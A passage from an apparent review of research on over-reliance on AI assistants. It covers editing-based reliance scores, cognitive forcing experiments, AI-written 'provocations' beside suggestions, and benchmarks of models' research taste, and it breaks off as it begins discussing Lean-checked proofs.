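Suppose a draft has two false claims and 150 words that count toward the reliance score. One editor corrects both claims by replacing six words and scores 0.96. Another replaces 60 words to improve the style, leaves both errors in place and scores 0.60. The first editor appears to rely on the AI much more, although her over-reliance rate is zero and the second editor's is 100%.

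The score also ignores some of the most useful corrections. Someone who has read the trials might change "Short naps improve vocabulary in young children" to "Short naps improved vocabulary in some young children". This limits the claim to what the trials found, and reverses the kind of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. But the software reduces "improved" to "improve" and probably drops "some", which is usually on standard lists of common words. The reliance score would probably stay at 1, the same as for an unedited sentence.

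Like other measures of editing, the score doesn't count checks that end without an edit. One participant made no changes but asked the AI several questions to test its accuracy. If PaperTrail helps users confirm that a draft is right, a high score is a sign of success.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recognise most of these limits and recommend that experts judge the edited texts without knowing which interface produced them. The researchers could start with the 52 texts they already have. A new experiment could also plant unsupported claims, overly broad findings and omissions in each draft, to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

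The researchers also compare PaperTrail to designs that make people reason before they accept an AI's output. But PaperTrail made that reasoning optional, because a participant could ignore every red card and submit the draft unchanged.

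## Making users reason before they accept: the cognitive forcing experiments

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users reason about an output before they continue. PaperTrail left that reasoning optional. In the original experiment, such steps reduced over-reliance but did not improve people's results overall. A 2026 experiment applied the method to AI-written plans and drafts, but its evidence is weaker than you would expect from its abstract.

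### Checklists and time-outs in medicine

Doctors sometimes miss a diagnosis because they settle on another one too early. According to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, the diagnoses doctors consider determine what information they collect, so one they leave out at the start may stay out even when evidence for it comes in. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* argues that warning doctors about settling too early does little good, because they do it when they believe they have already solved the case.

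The physician Pat Croskerry therefore proposed prompts that interrupt a doctor's reasoning at a fixed point. One is the diagnostic time-out. If a patient's asthma treatment has not worked, the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug. Checklists work in a similar way. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* lists one by Graber and colleagues, which has ten reflective questions for spotting situations where a diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

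The usual explanation is that people make most decisions by fast, automatic thinking and seldom use slower, deliberate thinking, which takes effort. An interruption gives them a chance to think deliberately.

Results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, and a study by Sherbino in which training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Unlike training, software can stop people every time without relying on them to remember, which is one reason the method looked promising for AI advice.

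### Three ways to delay a suggestion

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it misidentified the ingredient to remove.

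Each participant tried two versions of the task. In one version there was no AI. In two others the AI's suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing versions gave the same suggestion and explanation, but later:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.
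- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

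Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Cognitive forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right. The published averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right with forcing and 72% with plain explanations. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from greater suspicion of the AI rather than better judgement. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above any group's average.

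The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

### Who benefited and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. They conclude that forcing mainly helped the higher-scoring half. When the AI was wrong, that half chose both ingredients correctly 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The lower-scoring half went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

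The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Both halves improved by similar amounts on the easier measure, identifying the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The researchers analysed the halves separately instead of testing whether the two gains differed.

The half of participants who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations (3.44 against 3.75 on a five-point scale) and trusted the AI less when using them. The other half rated both kinds of design about equally. This is surprising because one would expect people who dislike mental effort to object more. The researchers suggest that such people might accept and benefit from stricter steps.

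Participants in this study found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they did not trust or like them significantly less. The study is still usually cited for the claim that effective forcing is unpopular. The stronger evidence for that claim is that people who trusted and liked a version more did worse when the AI was wrong. Some of that correlation would appear with any design, since a person who trusts an AI will probably both rate it highly and follow its mistakes. An effective forcing step may therefore not have to be unpleasant.

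### Questioning an AI's plan

The 2021 designs changed when people saw a suggestion but did not guide what they thought about. Many assistants now list the steps they will take so that users can catch misunderstandings, but a tidy plan can be as easy to accept as a fluent summary. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested interventions that direct users' reasoning towards an AI's plan.

The 214 online participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks. For each task, they received a plan and a finished draft and rated how ready these were to use. They then completed their group's forcing step, rated the plan and draft again, and wrote feedback for the AI. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts.

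Two tasks, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors. In the other three, the researchers planted an error in the plan and carried it over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step, the one for tidying up council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the one for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps.

The forcing step depended on the group:

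- **Assumptions:** participants chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in including it. They could pick an answer from a list or write their own.
- **WhatIf:** participants chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** participants did Assumptions, then WhatIf.
- **None:** participants clicked "Proceed".

A separate set of 12 interviews shows how Assumptions can help. One participant skimmed the draft on product reviews and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source material.

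The researchers counted over-reliance when a participant's feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. It was lowest with Assumptions and highest with WhatIf, a significant difference (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from None, which had a "Proceed" button. The experiment therefore does not establish that Assumptions reduced over-reliance compared with None, although the abstract says that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". WhatIf did worse than None, though not significantly, so some of the gap between Assumptions and WhatIf may exist because WhatIf distracted people.

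There is also reason to doubt the difference between Assumptions and WhatIf. Each person judged three faulty drafts, and people who miss one error are likely to miss others. The published effect size is consistent with a test that treated all 285 judgements in the two groups as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

The groups also lost different numbers of people. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have been almost equal in size, but 60 people finished in None and only 45 in Assumptions. At least 14 people must have dropped out of the Assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The step itself probably didn't drive them away, since 59 people finished in Both, which included it.

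The Assumptions questions were also more specific, because the language model GPT-4o wrote them for each step of each plan, while WhatIf used a fixed template. That may be why Assumptions worked better, and a tailored WhatIf question might do just as well.

The abstract's other claims have mixed support. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, which fits the claim that Assumptions did not increase cognitive load. Users' ratings of WhatIf and Assumptions in the experiment did not differ significantly either, although the abstract says users found WhatIf more helpful. In the interviews, six people preferred Assumptions and four preferred WhatIf.

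### An appendix that reverses the result

An appendix reports a model of the same data that accounts for repeated answers by the same person and for differences in personality and experience with AI. This should have addressed the problem of treating judgements as independent, but the model's results contradict the main text.

| Group | People | Accuracy of feedback, raw order | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
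|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | highest | 33% |
| Both | 59 | second | 42% |
| None | 60 | third | 52% |
| WhatIf | 50 | lowest | 58% |

In the statistical model, the odds of accurate feedback in the Assumptions condition were 0.45 times those in the None condition (p = .002). Taken literally, this means that the step recommended in the abstract made people much worse at judging the AI's work.

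The most likely explanation is that the outcome was coded backwards in the model, with wrong answers counted as right and right answers as wrong. The model's ranking of the groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking. People were also less accurate on the three faulty drafts in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. Adjusting for personality can't explain this second reversal, because the same people did all five tasks. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the model as consistent with the raw results, and write that Assumptions made people less likely to detect errors incorrectly. But they never say that the outcome is reversed, and in the appendix's summary they state that Assumptions had the lowest accuracy.

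A simple reversal would still leave some discrepancies. It would turn the odds ratio of 0.45 into about 2.2 in favour of Assumptions over None, which would be the strongest evidence for forcing in the study. However, another test in the appendix, which corrects for comparing several groups, finds no significant difference between these two (p = .33), even though such a correction should raise a p-value of .002 to only about .01. The gap between Assumptions and WhatIf is also 25 percentage points in the model, while the effect size in the main text implies at most about 12.

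Only a correction or the original data can resolve this. Until then, the study gives some reason to prefer Assumptions to WhatIf, but little evidence that either is better than using neither.

### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's

For literature work, the most relevant forcing step is probably having users write something themselves first. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested this with 34 employees of a large company. Participants answered eight questions from staff about topics such as parental leave and travel. For each question, they had a company document and an AI-written answer, which was wrong half the time.

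One group wrote its own answer before seeing the AI's. Another read the document before seeing the question. A third saw the document with the sentences most similar to the AI's answer highlighted in colour. Each person had the extra step in only half the tasks.

None of the steps significantly reduced the harm from wrong AI answers. Final answers met an average of 4.3 out of six quality criteria when the AI was wrong and 5.8 when it was right. Participants used 13% of the wrong AI answers and 92% of the right ones, so there was little over-reliance to reduce. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

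The individual mistakes are more informative. When someone asked how to pay for a private hotel stay, the AI wrongly said they could use the company credit card. One participant copied this and then added the correct rule, that staff should pay with their own card, so the answer contradicted itself. Another participant, who had to answer before seeing the AI's response, wrote that they did not have the information. They then saw the AI's wrong answer and submitted a paraphrase of it. Writing first gives people an answer to compare with the AI's, but they may still trust the AI's more.

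A much larger experiment, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), tested whether writing first has more effect than waiting. In it, 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group had no AI, and a second had an ordinary chatbot. A third group started with a chatbot in a tutoring mode that did not write text for them, and the ordinary mode unlocked once their essay contained a position and at least one supporting claim. A fourth group had the same two modes, but each person's ordinary mode unlocked after the same amount of time as it had for someone in the third group.

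AI text made up 47% of the average essay with the ordinary chatbot, 27% when people had to write first and 25% when they only had to wait. Requiring people to write a position and a claim first therefore reduced copying no more than a delay with a tutor did. But people who had to write first sent more messages to the chatbot, about 7.7 each, compared with 5.4 for those who waited and 3.4 for users of the ordinary chatbot.

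Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it did not support. People who had written first finished this task faster than the other two AI groups and were about as good at spotting flawed passages as those who had waited. But they had spent longer on the essay than users of the ordinary chatbot, so they saved no time overall. Across all four groups, participants recognised only 49% of the flawed passages (779 of 1,592). The comparison with the waiting group is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and about a third of its members never received the unlock.

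### Fragments, riddles and other obstacles

Other designers make the chatbot itself harder to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six such chatbots for short writing tasks. One hid its reply after 15 seconds. Another showed its reply only while the user held down four keys in the corners of the keyboard. Of the other four, one limited its reply to one sentence, one answered only with questions, one required prompts of at least 20 words, and one asked users to draft their own reply first.

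All six designs increased workload and took longer than ordinary ChatGPT, but they also made people feel more ownership of their text. On average, they even took longer than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons to use an assistant. The chatbot that only asked questions improved people's memory of the text the most. People who drafted a reply first remembered no more than ChatGPT users, although many liked being asked for their own view. These results don't show whether people would catch more errors.

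In *Drag or Traction*, a study of six designers, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) hid every second word of an AI's ideas, revealed the words slowly, or replaced the ideas with cryptic metaphors. Some participants used the remaining words as prompts for their own ideas, or thought of ideas while they waited. One used the metaphor of a labyrinth to come up with a maze game. Another rejected all three methods, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on".

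Fragments and metaphors may suit brainstorming, because an incomplete idea can still be useful to a user who has to develop it anyway. They make little sense for reporting evidence, because an incomplete summary is harder to check. If a tool hid every second word of a sentence about a nap trial, our researcher could not tell whether the sentence matched the paper.

In *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026) suggest a gentler step for ideas, in which the assistant asks users why they are rejecting an idea before it disappears. They have not tested this, but it would at least leave a record of the user's reasons, which could be useful when coauthors later ask why the project took the direction it did.

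The best time to offer AI help may also depend on how much time the user has. Su and colleagues cite work by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when time was short, but could harm it when they had enough time. Delaying AI help might therefore suit a doctoral student in her first month, but not the night before a submission.

### When a forcing step is worth its cost

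None of these experiments kept participants much longer than an hour, so they can't show whether a forcing step still works on the hundredth summary. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and answering a question about assumptions could become just as automatic. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants answered more assumption questions than required, on average, which is encouraging, but they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

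Some people evade a step meant to make them think the first time they encounter it. When Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies, which made their prompts longer but no more thoughtful.

Cognitive forcing might increase reliance on AI in tasks that don't include the forcing step. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, people who had to write first on some tasks used the AI's answer in 61% of the tasks without that step, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The difference was not significant (p = .09), but the researchers suspect that people were making up for the earlier effort.

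The earlier rule of thumb for checking can also estimate roughly how long a forcing step may take. The step is worthwhile if it takes less time than the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors people catch because of it, times the time lost per error. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, an undetected error wastes 60 minutes, and the step lowers over-reliance by 16 percentage points, as in the meal experiment. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.16 × 60 minutes, or about 58 seconds per claim. If the step also makes people reject another 5% of correct claims, losing five minutes each time, the saving falls to about 44 seconds. With those rejections included, if only 2% of claims are wrong, the step loses more time than it saves, however short it is.

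These numbers are an illustration, but they give some reason not to interrupt users at every claim. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. Ashktorab and colleagues also recommend it when the AI is unsure. Choosing these cases requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, as does marking the riskiest claims in a summary.

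Designers can also decide where to add a step by how much work depends on the claim. If an error would ruin 40 hours of work, a step with the same 16-point effect saves almost eight minutes per claim on average, even when only 2% of claims are wrong. The user usually knows which claims her work depends on, so an assistant could add a step only when she marks a finding as a reason for her own study, and not during background reading.

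She should probably also be able to turn the step off. Kocaballi and colleagues warn that people abandon tools with obstacles they can't escape. But the designer who rejected every obstacle in their study had also copied the AI's ideas word for word when there were no obstacles, so the people who most need a forcing step may be the first to switch it off. A reasonable compromise is to let users choose their settings before they start a project, when they can weigh the risks calmly because they aren't trying to finish a paragraph.

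### An untested design for literature summaries

The following example is an untested design. Our nap researcher asks an assistant whether naps help young children learn words. Before showing its summary, the assistant prompts her to write one sentence on what she expects the trials to show and one on what result would change her plans. She writes that naps probably help children remember new words the next day, and that she would reconsider her study if the benefit disappeared within a week.

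The summary then appears beside her two sentences. She marks the claim that matters most to her study, for instance that children who napped learned more words than children who did not. The assistant asks what must be true of the trial for this claim to hold. She answers that the comparison group must have stayed awake, opens the passage describing that group, and finds that many of those children also napped.

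Participants in the meal experiment wrote their own answers to compare with the AI's. She can't do that because she has not read the papers, but the expectation she states in the first part helps her notice surprises. She may then examine surprising claims closely but accept errors that match her expectation, so the second part has her check the most important claim whether or not it surprises her. It borrows the question about assumptions from Ghosh and colleagues, but has her go to the source, where she can find out whether the assumption is true.

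The assistant should also keep her sentences separate from the AI's text. Otherwise she might just join the two, like the participant who gave both rules about the hotel bill.

A test should compare this design with showing the same summary immediately and with showing it after an equally long wait without questions. The second comparison would show whether the questions add anything to the delay. The summaries would need planted errors, some that fit the reader's expectation and some that contradict it. If readers caught only the errors that contradict it, the design would mostly be reinforcing what they already believed.

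## Attaching criticism to AI suggestions: the provocations study

A provocation is a short AI-written criticism or alternative shown beside an AI suggestion. It points out a weakness in the suggestion, whereas a forcing step leaves the user to find the weaknesses herself. In a small 2025 study, provocations got people thinking about problems with the AI's suggestions, but most measurements showed no clear effect. Current models are poor judges of research proposals, so some of their criticism is bound to be wrong.

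### From assistant to provocateur

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) describes a professor of American history who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot answered that the general consensus was that Jefferson was "a complex and contradictory figure" who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. Checking this answer for errors would achieve little, because it is mostly a judgement. A historian would ask who constructed the account, what sources they used and how other accounts differ, but readers without that training may not think to ask these questions.

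Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, therefore proposes that AI should act as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant. As a provocateur, it would criticise the user's report instead of writing it, raising questions about where the arguments are weak, what assumptions they rest on, and whether the work is worth doing. For the Jefferson question, the chatbot could have added questions to help the reader evaluate its answer, or replaced the prose with a map of the evidence for and against each claim.

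Sarkar calls these criticisms "fallible provocations", so they are not meant as verdicts. Sarkar also warns that constant criticism would frustrate users, and leaves open how many provocations to show and how often. Some support for the proposal comes from education, where Salomon found that periodically asking students questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" led to lasting improvement in their reading comprehension. Sarkar notes that such results may not carry over to professionals, whose needs and constraints differ from those of students.

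### A critic on every card

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested provocations on shortlisting, or choosing a few items from a long list. Researchers shortlist when they decide which of 100 search results to read. In the prototype, the user loads a spreadsheet and types a goal, and the AI suggests factors for ranking the rows. Each factor has a card with a criterion and an importance rating that the user can edit. When the user applies a factor, every row that meets the criterion gains 1 point if the factor's importance is high, 0.66 if medium and 0.33 if low. The rows with the most points form the shortlist.

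The provocation appears in a yellow box on the card and reads like a plain warning, at most two sentences long. In one task, the goal was to prioritise children among charities' grant applications, and one factor was whether an application mentioned them. According to its provocation, this might exclude grants that help children indirectly. In the researchers' illustration, a fictional grants officer reads that "more detailed proposals do not guarantee success". She thinks of past performance as a better factor, then realises that her spreadsheet has no data on it.

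The 24 participants were mostly experienced spreadsheet users. Half shortlisted charities and half picked films for a "family movie night of bad movies". Within each task, half saw provocations and half saw the same cards without them. Nobody tried both versions, because people who had seen provocations might have stayed critical when later working without them. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then filled in questionnaires and were interviewed.

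### What people thought about

Drosos and colleagues sorted the remarks using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks kinds of thinking from recalling facts to judging ideas. They added metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

| Kind of thinking | Example from a participant who saw provocations |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Worked out what box office performance measures |
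| Analysis | Saw a need to "cast the net a bit wider" with more keywords |
| Synthesis | Added a new factor to narrow the list |
| Evaluation | Decided that other factors were better signs of a film's quality than box office performance |
| Metacognition | Looked at the results and asked, "what did I miss instead?" |

Participants thought about the provocations instead of simply obeying them. After reading one about scores on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, a participant reconsidered how important the scores were because critics know more about films. Another gave the scores less weight after wondering how many people had contributed to them.

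These examples are good evidence that a provocation can prompt such thinking, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers took them only from the provocation group and kept only the kinds of remark that never occurred in the other group. The tasks had no correct answer, so nobody could tell whether the extra thinking produced better shortlists. Sarkar was testing his own proposal, and the team acknowledges a risk of bias towards it. To counter this, they looked for opposing interpretations and discarded many of their initial themes.

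### Mostly no measurable difference

The quantitative results are much weaker. None of the differences in this table is statistically significant.

| Measure | Provocations | No provocations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of shortlists, charities (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of shortlists, films | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Total actions in the interface | 155 | 152 |
| Self-reported reflection, standard questionnaire | 3.31 | 3.59 |
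| Self-reported reflection on working with AI | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system | 5.29 | 5.04 |

With 12 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of finding a significant effect only if the true effect was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. It could therefore have missed a useful benefit. The less similar shortlists are encouraging, since AI help often makes people's work more alike, but shortlists would also diverge if provocations led people to make arbitrary changes.

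More worryingly, people with provocations agreed less than people without them that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.08 against 4.08 out of 5). They also agreed less that the task required them to understand the subject of the data. Drosos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance on the provocations. A user who sees a warning on every card may feel that somebody has already looked for the flaws. Three questions showed significant differences, all towards less reflection in the provocation group, but this is weak evidence because the two reflection questionnaires had 30 questions in total, and one or two significant differences would be expected by chance.

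The evidence for provocations in this study is qualitative. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested a related method quantitatively in the larger experiment, with inconclusive results, but they asked people to find the AI's assumptions themselves instead of showing them a criticism.

### Five things that affected people's response

Participants' comments suggest when people are likely to ignore provocations. Urgency came up most often. One participant thought provocations might deter somebody who wanted "a quick and dirty job" but would help a lot in a large project. The importance of the task mattered too. Another participant would happily choose films without much thought, but wanted to think more before giving somebody thousands of pounds.

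What participants got from the provocations depended on their expertise. One who knew little about charities had not considered, before reading the provocations, that a new charity might have no track record. Another who knew more about the subject found nothing new in them.

The fourth factor was actionability, or whether the user could do anything about the criticism. One participant wanted a button to apply the criticism, and tended to ignore provocations without a clear next step because they were used to ignoring "fluff" in warnings. Another preferred not to be told exactly what to do. Drosos and colleagues describe a range from suggestions that the tool applies automatically to ones that send the user to find new data. Automatic changes need the least effort, but they would defeat the purpose by leaving the user nothing to think about.

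The last factor was the user's responsibility, and one participant's comment suggests why it could matter. If the tool left out a client's favourite field, the participant said, the client would want to know why. A researcher who has to defend a study plan to her coauthors may have a similar reason to read the criticism.

### Two provocations for a nap study

Suppose an assistant suggests that our nap researcher test whether naps improve bilingual children's vocabulary, using a standard English test. A made-up provocation beside this idea could read:

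> An English test misses words that children know only in their other language. Testing both languages could change the result.

She can act on this before she recruits anyone. A general warning that small samples limit the conclusions would apply to almost any study, so she would soon learn to skip such warnings.

Now suppose the assistant summarises the literature by saying that six trials found a benefit from naps. The provocation might be:

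> Four of these six trials come from the same laboratory. Do the other two find a benefit of similar size?

The summary could match its sources and still give her too much confidence, so tracing each claim to a passage would not reveal the problem. She can confirm the criticism in a couple of minutes from the author lists, especially if the assistant links to them. But a provocation does not replace checking the claims, and an interesting remark about laboratories may distract her from other errors in the summary, such as a misreported sample size.

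### Questions before any suggestion

Both of these provocations reach the researcher together with the AI's suggestion, which may already have shaped her thinking. InciteResearch, a system that Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, built for researchers who sense a problem but can't yet state it, questions the user first:

1. It holds two rounds of questions with the user. The questions must be concrete enough to bring a particular paper or type of method to mind. If an answer names a specific frustration, the system asks about its causes, and if the answer is vague, it tries another angle.
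2. It turns the answers into a profile with five parts: the frustration, the researcher's motivation, her constraints, her taste in research, and a refined topic.
3. It lists hidden assumptions in a possible research direction and selects one to break.
4. It derives a method from the broken assumption, then looks for simpler alternatives, unnecessary parts and cases in which the method would fail.

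The system chooses which assumption to challenge by scoring how feasible it would be to drop each one and how novel the result would be, then multiplying the two scores. Suppose our researcher assumes that children must nap in a laboratory (feasibility 0.9, novelty 0.3) and that vocabulary is the right outcome to measure (0.6 and 0.6). The products are 0.27 and 0.36, so the system would challenge her choice of outcome.

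Asking first helps because she must put her own view into words before she sees the AI's. A question also contains fewer claims that could be wrong. But after the two rounds, the current version runs the remaining steps without her and presents a finished proposal. She doesn't see the objections in time to answer them, whereas a user with provocations can respond to each one.

Yu and Qiu tested the system on 52 vague starting points in four fields, such as brain networks and extreme weather. Its proposals scored higher on average than those from a prompt-based baseline, with 4.25 versus 3.67 for novelty and 4.40 versus 3.81 for impact. These scores don't measure how much anyone thought. A language model drafted the starting points and people refined them, so they may not resemble researchers' real hunches.

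Yu and Qiu describe the output as a clearer form of what the researcher may already know. This is hard to accept for some of their examples. In one, the starting point for a climate study is a remark that luggage fitted into a space after somebody rearranged it. Most of the ideas in a proposal based on this remark must come from the model.

### The critic is also a model

Both approaches rely on a model's judgement of research, either to criticise an idea or to decide which assumption is worth breaking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored, discussed in pairs and scored again. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The model being tested has to pick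 the proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human experts is 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 is only barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with models' other abilities.

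Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Those 18 are closer to what a research assistant has to judge when it offers a user several ideas for one project. The sample is tiny, but Baig and colleagues found a likely reason for such failures. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

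Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An assistant could run each comparison in both orders and discard criticism that depends on the order. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. However, high effort is hard to use for provocations, because a comment beside every suggestion has to appear quickly and cheaply.

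The human figure of 77% is less reliable than it looks. It applies to the clearest cases, and Baig and colleagues estimated it by comparing scores from different researchers. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model did little written reasoning and could not search the web. The schedule supports the first point, since it allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More fundamentally, the test treats an expert's preference as the right answer, and experts' ratings of ideas are a poor guide to how the ideas turn out.

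### Better at methods than at choosing questions

Models do much better at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight fixed research problems and had another AI agent run the experiments they proposed. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads this benchmark, though leaked information may have inflated its score.

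Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In computing, Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals matched human researchers' problems more often than their methods. The two results need not conflict, because a proposal can match a published problem without being a good choice, and a method that differs from the published one can still work.

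These results suggest that a model's criticism of the vocabulary test deserves more weight than its criticism of the decision to study naps at all. But none of them measures criticism directly, and a model that ranks two proposals wrongly may still identify a real flaw in one of them.

### What a wrong criticism costs

One can reply that a provocation doesn't need to be right to help. A participant in the shortlisting study dismissed a provocation about box office performance as "not useful", but only after considering what it would take to look into the issue. Explaining why a criticism is irrelevant can make people clearer about what is relevant. Salomon's question about the image a text creates helped students even though it contains no claim.

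This reply works when the user can recognise a bad criticism quickly. If the assistant wrongly tells our nap researcher that somebody has already run her bilingual trial, she may spend an afternoon searching for a paper that doesn't exist, or she may believe the criticism and drop a good idea.

The following illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose she considers 100 ideas, of which 20 are good, and drops every idea that the critic rejects. The critic is right equally often about good and bad ideas. (Accuracy on pairs of proposals would not translate exactly into accuracy on single ones.)

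| Critic's accuracy | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Share of kept ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 12 | 32 | 27% |
| 77% | 15 | 18 | 46% |

If the critic guesses at random, she loses half of her good ideas, and the share of good ideas on her list stays the same. If it is right 60% of the time, that share rises a little, but she still loses 8 of the 20 good ideas. When the critic objects, she would do better to run a quick test than to drop the idea. For example, she could investigate the bilingual vocabulary problem in one pilot session with a few families.

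Mistaken criticisms probably harm newcomers most. In the shortlisting study, the non-expert learned something new from the provocations but the expert did not, so the people most likely to be influenced by a criticism are also the least able to see that it is wrong. For a first-year student, the assistant should therefore attach a source to every factual objection and say what observation would show that the objection is mistaken. The assistant would do better to ask the student, as an open question, whether a project is worth doing, without giving its own answer, and let the student discuss it with a supervisor.

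## Correct results without understanding: machine-checked proofs and the STOC 2027 rules

An AI critic can be wrong about an idea, and the user may have no quick way to find out. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians can rely on an AI-written proof that nobody has read, if people check the statement it proves. But a proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it, and some theoretical computer scientists now want authors and job candidates to show that they understand their own work.

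### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Mathematicians writing an ordinary paper skip steps that readers can fill in, but in Lean every step must follow by fixed rules of logic from definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic axioms. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

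Until recently, few people wrote machine-checked proofs because it took too long. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

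By the earlier rule of thumb, a Lean check is worth running even when an error is unlikely, because it finds nearly all errors in the reasoning and takes computing time but little human attention.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

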